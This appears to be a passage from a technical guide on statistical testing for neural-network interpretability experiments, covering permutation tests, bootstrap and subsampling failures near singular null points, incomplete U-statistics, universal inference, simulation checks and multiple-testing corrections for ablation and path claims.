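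A randomisation test compares the real data with shuffled or sign-flipped versions. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) calls the set of all these versions the orbit of the data. If the transformations form a group, every version in an orbit has that same orbit. All of them therefore share one cutoff, the 95th percentile of the test statistic across the orbit, and at most 5% of them exceed it. If every version is equally likely under the null, the real data exceed the cutoff at most 5% of the time. This proof does not involve parameters or large samples, so singular points do not affect it. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) shows that, under a mild condition, the versions share an orbit only if the transformations form a group.

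But many nulls do not make every version equally likely. Suppose we test the path null $ab=0$ and measure both edges on every prompt. If $a=0$ and its measurements are symmetric around zero, we can flip their signs. If $b=0$, we can do the same with the measurements of $b$. We don't know from the null which edge is zero, so we have to run a sign-flip test on each edge and reject only if both tests reject, which is again a joint significance test.

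Comparing two means causes a similar difficulty. Suppose we ablate a head on 100 handwritten prompts and 400 prompts from templates, and the null is that the average drop in logit difference is the same for both. Shuffling prompts between the groups gives an exact test if the drops have the same distribution in both groups, but not if only their means are equal. A formula in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) gives the error rate. If the standard deviation is 2 for the handwritten prompts and 1 for the others, a 5% test rejects a true null about 18% of the time. If the standard deviations are swapped, it rejects about 0.4% of the time.

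The solution is to divide the difference in means by its standard error and recalculate both after every shuffle. Chung and Romano prove that this test is exact when the distributions are identical and has the right error rate in large samples when only the means are equal. They give a similar correction for medians, for which the uncorrected test usually has the wrong error rate even when the groups are the same size.

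The number of shuffles also affects how reproducible the result is. Suppose the p-value would be 0.04 if we used every possible shuffle. With 100 random shuffles, the reported p-value is 0.05 or less only 63% of the time, so two researchers with the same data could easily disagree. With 10,000 shuffles they would almost certainly agree, but this takes a lot of computation if each shuffle means retraining a probe. *More Efficient Exact Group-Invariance Testing* (2022) reduces the computation by replacing the random shuffles with a small, carefully chosen subgroup of all possible shuffles. A subgroup is itself a group, so the test's guarantee still holds.

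### The least favourable cutoff

The least favourable cutoff is the largest cutoff needed at any point in the null set. As given earlier, it is 3.84 for two crossing lines and 5.14 for a half-line.

For a new null set, we have to search for the largest cutoff over all distances from the singular point, and over any other parameters that affect the distribution, such as the correlation between estimates. Andrews and Guggenberger (2005), in *The Limit of Finite Sample Size and a Problem with Subsampling*, show that using the larger of the cutoffs at the singular point and far away from it often fails, because a point in between can require an even larger cutoff. They warn that the full search can be intractable.

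Even when we can find the least favourable cutoff, it may be larger than necessary for most of the null set. We can instead let the cutoff depend on the data. Suppose the null is that neither of two ablations hurts performance, so their effects satisfy $\mu_1\le0$ and $\mu_2\le0$. If the estimates are independent, the least favourable cutoff is 4.23, the value needed when both effects are zero. *Adaptive Critical Value for Constrained Likelihood Ratio Testing* (2018) proves that a test with a data-dependent cutoff is valid. In this example, its cutoff is 3.84 if one estimated effect is positive and 5.99 if both are.

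Neither cutoff is always better. If one true effect is strongly negative and the other is zero, the test rejects 2.5% of the time with the adaptive cutoff and 2.0% with the fixed cutoff. If both are zero, it rejects 3.75% of the time with the adaptive cutoff and 5% with the fixed cutoff. The adaptive cutoff makes it easier to detect harm from one ablation but harder to detect moderate harm from both.

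A rejection rate below 5% at some null points is not necessarily a defect. *A Projection Framework for Testing Shape Restrictions That Form Convex Cones* (2019) points out that an ordinary one-sided t-test of $\mu\le0$ almost never rejects when $\mu$ is far below zero. Requiring a rate of exactly 5% at every null point can lead to tests with very poor power, or to strange tests like the exact path test that rejects when both $z$ values are near zero.

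### Bootstrap and subsampling

Resampling avoids working out a cutoff by hand, but the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable at a boundary. Andrews (1997), in *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap*, considers a mean that cannot be negative, so the estimate is the sample average or zero, whichever is larger. If the true mean is zero, the estimate is zero in half of all samples. But if our estimate is one standard error above zero, the bootstrap treats it as the true mean, as with path products, and only 16% of the bootstrap estimates are zero, however much data we have.

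The same thing happens if we estimate the largest effect an ablation can have on any prompt. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) shows that the bootstrap fails for the maximum of a range. About 63% of bootstrap samples contain the largest observed value, so the bootstrap assigns about the same probability to an error of exactly zero, when the true probability for continuous data is zero.

*Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) checks for these failures by measuring how far the bootstrap distribution is from a normal distribution. Near a boundary, the gap remains even in large samples, so a large gap suggests that the bootstrap is unreliable.

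In 2009, Drton suggested the bootstrap as a possible way to handle complicated singularities. Drton and Williams (2011), in *Quantifying the failure of bootstrap likelihood ratio tests*, found that the usual bootstrap likelihood ratio test is always liberal when the null set is a convex cone, meaning that its size is above the stated level. For null sets of other shapes, its size can be above or below that level.

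Simulating new data from the best-fitting point of the null hypothesis sometimes gives a rejection rate close to the intended one. When the null is a half-line, we calculate that a 5% test using this method rejects about 6% of the time at the endpoint, compared with 9.8% for the ordinary chi-square test. When the null is two crossing lines, the method rejects less than 1% of the time at the crossing, but slightly more than 5% of the time about three standard errors away.

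An adjusted bootstrap can still be invalid. Claiming that an ablation helps on some templates and hurts on others requires rejecting the null that all its effects have the same sign. *Testing Sign Agreement* (2026) proves that a published bootstrap test of this null can exceed its stated level in large samples. We calculate that the test rejects about 6.5% of the time for three templates with independent estimates, when two have no effect and one has a clearly positive effect.

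For variances, *Bootstrap test procedure for variance components in nonlinear mixed effects models* (2023) shrinks the estimates towards zero before simulating new data, and proves that the resulting distribution is correct in large samples even when the Fisher information is singular. As with the adaptive bootstrap for paths, such a method is worth checking at points close to the boundary as well as on it.

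#### Smaller samples

Subsampling recalculates the statistic on many random subsets of the data and uses the 95th percentile of the resulting values as the cutoff. The $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap does the same with $m$ observations drawn with replacement. Each subset in subsampling is a sample from the true distribution, so the method is correct at every fixed null point in large samples. In theory, the subsets must grow with the data while becoming a negligible fraction of it, but this condition does not determine what size to use for 400 prompts.

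A true value can also be far from the singular point for the full sample but close to it for the subsets. In a path test with 10,000 prompts, suppose $a=0$ and $b$ is three standard errors from zero. For subsets of 100 prompts, the standard errors are ten times as large, so $b$ is only 0.3 standard errors from zero. The subsets therefore behave almost as if the true value were at the singular point, and they give a cutoff of about 1.5 instead of 3.84. With that cutoff, the full-sample test rejects the true null about 20% of the time.

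Andrews and Guggenberger show that subsampling can reject a true null too often at every sample size. *Asymptotic Size and a Problem with Subsampling* (2009) also covers the $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap. For a null set of two crossing lines, their approach implies that a nominal 5% subsampling test has a size of about 22% in large samples. For a half-line, subsampling is conservative because the endpoint requires a larger cutoff than the rest of the null set.

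The error rate can be much larger. In one of their examples, we test whether $\mu_1$ is zero when a second mean $\mu_2$ cannot be negative. If the two sample averages have a correlation close to −1 and $\mu_2$ is zero, a positive error in the first average almost always comes with a negative second average. The restriction on $\mu_2$ lets us correct both, so the estimate of $\mu_1$ is hardly ever positive. Subsets that behave as if $\mu_2$ were zero therefore give a one-sided cutoff near zero. If $\mu_2$ is many standard errors from zero in the full sample, the full statistic is approximately normal and exceeds this cutoff about half the time when $\mu_1$ is zero.

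One remedy is a hybrid test, which uses the larger of the subsampling cutoff and the ordinary one. It restores the 5% limit in this one-sided example, but in a two-sided version its size is still 10%. *Hybrid and Size‐Corrected Subsampling Methods* (Andrews and Guggenberger, 2009) also gives methods for correcting the cutoff. For two crossing lines, the subsampling cutoff is at most about 3.84, so the hybrid test offers no advantage over using 3.84.

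Subsampling is especially unreliable when the same data are used to choose the model. *Incorrect asymptotic size of subsampling procedures based on post-consistent model selection estimators* (Andrews and Guggenberger, 2009) proves that, in a very simple regular model, the worst-case coverage of a subsampling interval falls to zero as the sample grows. Reporting a subsampling interval for the effect of a circuit chosen on the same prompts would be risky for the same reason.

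### Incomplete U-statistics

Another approach is to add enough randomness to the statistic that its variance cannot vanish at a singular point. Sturma, Drton and Leung (2022), in *Testing Many and Possibly Singular Polynomial Constraints*, do this for null sets defined by polynomial equations and inequalities.

For the path null $ab=0$, suppose prompt $i$ gives measurements $a_i$ and $b_i$ with means $a$ and $b$. For two different prompts, let

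$$h_{ij}=\tfrac12(a_ib_j+a_jb_i).$$

The prompts are independent, so the average value of $h_{ij}$ is $ab$. A complete U-statistic averages $h_{ij}$ over all pairs of prompts. An incomplete U-statistic averages it over a random selection of about $N$ pairs, and its variance is approximately

$$\frac{4\sigma_g^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_h^2}{N}.$$

Here $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of $h_{ij}$ over pairs. To find $\sigma_g^2$, we hold one prompt fixed and average over the other, which gives $\tfrac12(a_ib+ab_i)$, then take the variance over prompts. If both edges are zero, $\sigma_g^2$ is zero, which is why the usual formula fails at the crossing, but $\sigma_h^2$ is still positive. With 1,000 prompts and 2,000 randomly selected pairs, any two pairs rarely share a prompt, so the average over pairs behaves much like the average of 2,000 independent measurements and is approximately normal.

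With all 499,500 pairs, the second term would be tiny, and the statistic would again be far from normal at the crossing. The method therefore requires $N$ to grow no faster than the number of prompts. Sturma and colleagues recommend $N=2n$.

They test many constraints at once by dividing each estimate by its standard error and taking the largest result. To find the cutoff, they use a multiplier bootstrap:

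1. Calculate how far each selected $h$ value is from its average, and do the same for the estimated contribution of each observation.
2. Multiply all these deviations by independent standard normal numbers and combine them into a simulated set of errors with approximately the right variances and correlations.
3. Divide the simulated errors by the standard errors and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random numbers, for example 1,000 times, and use the 95th percentile as the cutoff.

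Their main example is the claim that a single hidden cause explains the correlations among 15 variables, which implies 2,730 equations. They simulated 500 data sets with 500 observations each. When one correlation was strong and the rest were close to zero, the true point was near a singular point, and the ordinary likelihood ratio test rejected the true null far too often. The new test's rejection rate stayed close to or below its stated level for every $N$ they tried.

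Larger values of $N$ gave more power. They also made error rates more accurate at a regular point, but smaller values did so near singular points. With a large $N$, the test was about as powerful in the regular setting as the likelihood ratio test.

They also tested whether gene activity in several species fits a proposed family tree, using 500 random selections of 1,000 genes each. The average p-value was about $10^{-15}$ for the likelihood ratio test and 0.0011 for theirs. Both tests reject the tree, but the result of their test does not depend on the tree being far from a singular point.

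For a single path, however, the extra randomness makes a real effect harder to detect. Suppose the measurements of each edge have mean 0.15 and standard deviation 1, and vary independently across 400 prompts. We calculate that the joint significance test detects the path 72% of the time, and the incomplete U-statistic with $N=800$ only 13% of the time. The incomplete U-statistic is more useful when there are many constraints and no one has worked out a safe cutoff.

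The method does not need a likelihood, but $\sigma_h^2$ must not be zero. For a perfect circuit, the discrepancy is zero on every prompt, so random selection adds no variation and the method fails.

### Universal inference

Universal inference, the split-sample likelihood test discussed earlier for variances and clusters, is valid for any null set. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2020), in *Universal Inference*, introduced it in general form. We use one part of the data to estimate the parameters without the null's restriction, and call the result $\hat\theta_1$. On the other part, with likelihood $L_0$, we find the best value in the null set, $\hat\theta_0$. The statistic is

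$$U=\frac{L_0(\hat\theta_1)}{L_0(\hat\theta_0)},$$

and we reject the null at level $\alpha$ if $U>1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% test.

The proof that this test is valid takes three steps:

1. Hold the first part of the data fixed, so that $\hat\theta_1$ is a constant. If $\theta^*$ is the true value and $p_\theta(y)$ is the density of the second part of the data, then
$$E\!\left[\frac{L_0(\hat\theta_1)}{L_0(\theta^*)}\right]=\int\frac{p_{\hat\theta_1}(y)}{p_{\theta^*}(y)}\,p_{\theta^*}(y)\,dy\le\int p_{\hat\theta_1}(y)\,dy=1.$$
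2. If the null is true, $\theta^*$ is in the null set. Since $\hat\theta_0$ is the best value in that set, $L_0(\hat\theta_0)\ge L_0(\theta^*)$. So $U$ is at most the ratio in step 1, and its average is also at most 1.
3. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable with an average of at most 1 exceeds $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

Nothing in the proof depends on the shape of the null set, the Fisher information or the sample size.

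#### An ablation example

In the earlier invented example, ablating a head on 400 prompts lowered the logit difference by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.003. Now suppose we split the prompts in half, with an average drop of 0.25 in the first half and 0.35 in the second. If the drops are normal with a known standard deviation of 2, then

$$\ln U=\frac{200}{2\times 2^2}\left(0.35^2-(0.35-0.25)^2\right)=2.81.$$

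This gives $U=16.7$, which is below the cutoff of 20, so the split test does not reject. Swapping the two halves gives $U=3.7$. Wasserman and colleagues prove that the average of the two values is also a valid statistic with the same cutoff. Here the average is 10.2, so it does not reject either.

In this simple problem, we calculate that a split test at the 5% level with equal halves rejects a true null only about 0.1% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.3, the ordinary test needs about 350 prompts and the split test about 1,140. The split method also loses precision in high dimensions, where the formulas in *Universal Inference* imply that its confidence region for the mean of a normal distribution has roughly twice the radius of the ordinary one.

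#### How to split the data

With only a few parameters, it is better to use more than half of the data for the test. With many parameters, more data should go to the estimate. Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio*, suggest a rule for high-dimensional problems. If the full parameter space has dimension $d$ and the null set has dimension $k$, the share of the data for the test should be about

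$$m_0=0.52-e^{-2.7k/d-1.05}.$$

This is 17% when the null set has far fewer dimensions than the full space, and close to 50% when it has nearly as many.

They also give an algorithm for particular values of $d$ and $k$. In a model with one hidden cause and 12 variables, the algorithm chose a test share of 41%, while an earlier formula gave 51%. In simulations with 2,000 observations, the 41% split had more power near both a singular point and a regular point. Combining the results of several random splits increased the power further.

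Timmy Tse and Anthony Davison proposed a smaller cutoff, based on the normal model, to make the test less conservative. Drton, Shi and Strieder (2022), in *Discussion of "A note on universal inference"*, object that the guarantee then no longer covers irregular problems, which are the main reason to use the method. Changing the split avoids this problem, as long as we choose the split without looking at the results.

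#### When there is no likelihood

Universal inference requires a likelihood, meaning a model for the probability of the data, which many ablation studies lack. We can calculate the drop in logit difference on every prompt, but we do not know how the drops are distributed across prompts. If we assume a normal distribution and the drops are heavily skewed, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. The method suits a probe that predicts labels or a model of clusters better, because these already have a likelihood. For scores between 0 and 1, a confidence sequence based on betting gives a similar guarantee without a likelihood.

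The optimizer must also find the parameter value in the null set that maximizes the likelihood $L_0$. If it stops at a value with lower likelihood, $L_0(\hat\theta_0)$ is too small and $U$ is too large. An upper bound on the maximum of $L_0$ over the null set can safely replace $L_0(\hat\theta_0)$.

### Matching the test to the null

| Null hypothesis | Recommended test | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
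| A signed mean effect is zero | t-test or sign-flip test | Independent prompts |
| Labels or scores are independent | Permutation test that repeats the whole procedure | Independent examples, or shuffles of whole groups |
| Two groups have the same mean | Permutation test of the difference divided by its standard error | Large samples if the distributions differ |
| A short list of mean changes is zero | Chi-square test of the whole list | Many more prompts than changes |
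| A long list of mean changes is zero | Sign flips of whole vectors, or the split-sample projection test | Symmetry for sign flips; large samples for projection |
| A non-negative discrepancy is negligible | Minimum-effect test or confidence sequence | A threshold chosen in advance |
| A variance across seeds is zero | Cutoff of 2.71 with many seeds; exact simulated distribution with few | Approximately normal effects |
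| A path has no effect | t-test of the directly measured path | Independent prompts |
| $ab=0$, with only separate edge estimates | Joint significance test | A valid test of each edge |
| A matrix has rank at most $r$ | Test every rank from 0 to $r$ and reject only if all reject | A valid test of each exact rank |
| Many polynomial constraints hold | Incomplete U-statistic with $N=2n$ | Independent observations |
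| A probe needs no extra hidden units | Test the output weights of randomly chosen units | Units chosen without looking at the labels |
| $k$ clusters are enough | Universal inference | A correct model of each cluster |
| Two fixed circuits are equally faithful | t-test of paired differences | New prompts, and enough on which the circuits differ |

### Simulating the error rate

It is rarely clear from a large-sample proof how large a sample has to be, so it is worth simulating the test before using it. We can check the error rate as follows:

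1. Choose true values in the null set at the singular point, at one, two and four standard errors from it, and far away.
2. Generate 10,000 data sets for each value, with as many prompts as in the real study.
3. Run the complete procedure on each data set, including any selection or tuning.
4. Record how often it rejects.

If the true rate is 5%, 10,000 runs estimate it with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A result of 5.3% is therefore within normal sampling error, but a result of 6% is cause for concern. With only 1,000 runs, the standard error would be 0.7 points.

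Simulated normal data may lack the skewness of real data. To keep that skewness, we can take the measured drops in logit difference, subtract their average and add the effect we want to simulate. We then treat these values as the whole population and sample from them with replacement.

The next table shows the error rates that such a check should find for three tests of $ab=0$. We calculated them for independent normal estimates with $a=0$. The test in the last column applies subsampling to the likelihood ratio statistic, with 1% of the prompts in each subset.

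| Distance of $b$ from zero, in standard errors | Sobel's test | Joint significance test | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 17% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 4.9% | 21% |
| 20 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 8% |

Subsampling rejects exactly 5% of the time at the crossing, so a researcher who checked only there would conclude that it was the best of the three. The problem appears only at the intermediate distances. We should also repeat the check with different correlations between the estimates, since these can change the result.

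Checking a test at a stricter level takes more runs. At a level of 0.0005, a correct test would reject only about five times in 10,000 runs, but about 500 times in a million, the number of runs Mitchell and colleagues used for each setting. They also compared the whole distribution of p-values with the straight line that a correct test should produce. When the data are counts, the statistic can take only certain values, so the plotted distribution has jumps that more runs cannot remove.

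#### Networks with known circuits

A simulation of this kind cannot detect a faulty ablation, such as the one Huang found in existing code. To check the whole experiment, we need a network whose circuit we already know, such as a transformer that Tracr compiled from a program. We can ablate a component that the program does not use, repeat the test on many new sets of prompts and count the rejections. Ablating a component that the program does use shows how often the test detects a real effect.

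An unused component in a compiled network may have no effect on any prompt, so every measured change is zero apart from rounding. Such a component is good for testing how the software handles ties and zero variances, but in a trained network almost every component has some effect. If we add small random numbers to the compiled weights, the unused components will have small effects too. We can measure these effects precisely on a very large set of prompts, then check whether a minimum-effect test on a few hundred prompts gives the right answer.

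### Correcting for many tests

For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each test to 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. Holm's method has more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, the next smallest with 0.05/143, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of any false positive to 5%, regardless of how the tests are related.

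In a broad search, a researcher may accept some false positives if they are a small share of the discoveries. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$th smallest is at most $0.05\,i/K$. It then rejects the $i$ nulls with the smallest p-values. This limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5% if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive correlation. For any other dependence, we can divide the thresholds by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$, which is about 5.6 for 144 tests.

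No correction for multiple testing is needed when a claim requires every test to reject. For example, the joint significance test can use the full 5% level for each of the two edges.

#### Errors that grow after correction

Corrections for multiple testing assume that very small p-values are accurate, which is hard to achieve with approximate tests. At the endpoint of a half-line, the ordinary chi-square test rejects about twice as often as it should at the 5% level, and about three times as often at the level corrected for 144 tests.

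Randomisation tests need enough shuffles to reach the corrected level, which for 144 heads means at least 2,879. Phipson and Smyth note that much published software leaves the 1s out of the p-value formula. Doing so does not reduce the number of shuffles needed because, as Hemerik and Goeman explain, the chance of a p-value of zero stays the same however strict the level is.

We can often gain power by setting the cutoff from the largest statistic in each shuffle, as in the search for a probe's best layer. Here, each shuffle is a set of sign flips, which must give a prompt the same sign in every head's data. If the heads' effects are strongly correlated, this cutoff is lower than Bonferroni's, because there are fewer independent chances of a false positive.

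Strieder and Drton observe that universal inference loses less power at strict significance levels. For 144 tests, the corrected cutoff for $U$ is 2,880. In terms of twice the logarithm, the correction raises the cutoff from 6.0 to 15.9, while the cutoff for an ordinary test with one degree of freedom rises from 3.8 to 12.8. The ratio of the two cutoffs therefore falls from about 1.6 to 1.2.

### What to report

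To let readers repeat the four-step check of the null set, a report should state what was random, how many independent units there were, and the null hypothesis as an equation or inequality. It should also give the estimates with their standard errors, so that readers can see how close the true value might be to a singular point. For a randomisation test, the report should add the number of shuffles and which groups they kept together. For universal inference, it should add the model and how the data were split.

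The number of tests should include every component, layer and score that the researchers tried, even those left out of the final paper. For example, researchers who search all 9,504 pairs of heads and report one path could give the $z$ value of each edge and the Bonferroni cutoff of 4.55. They could also state that they chose the prompts before the search, and give the highest rejection rate in their simulations and how far from the crossing it occurred.
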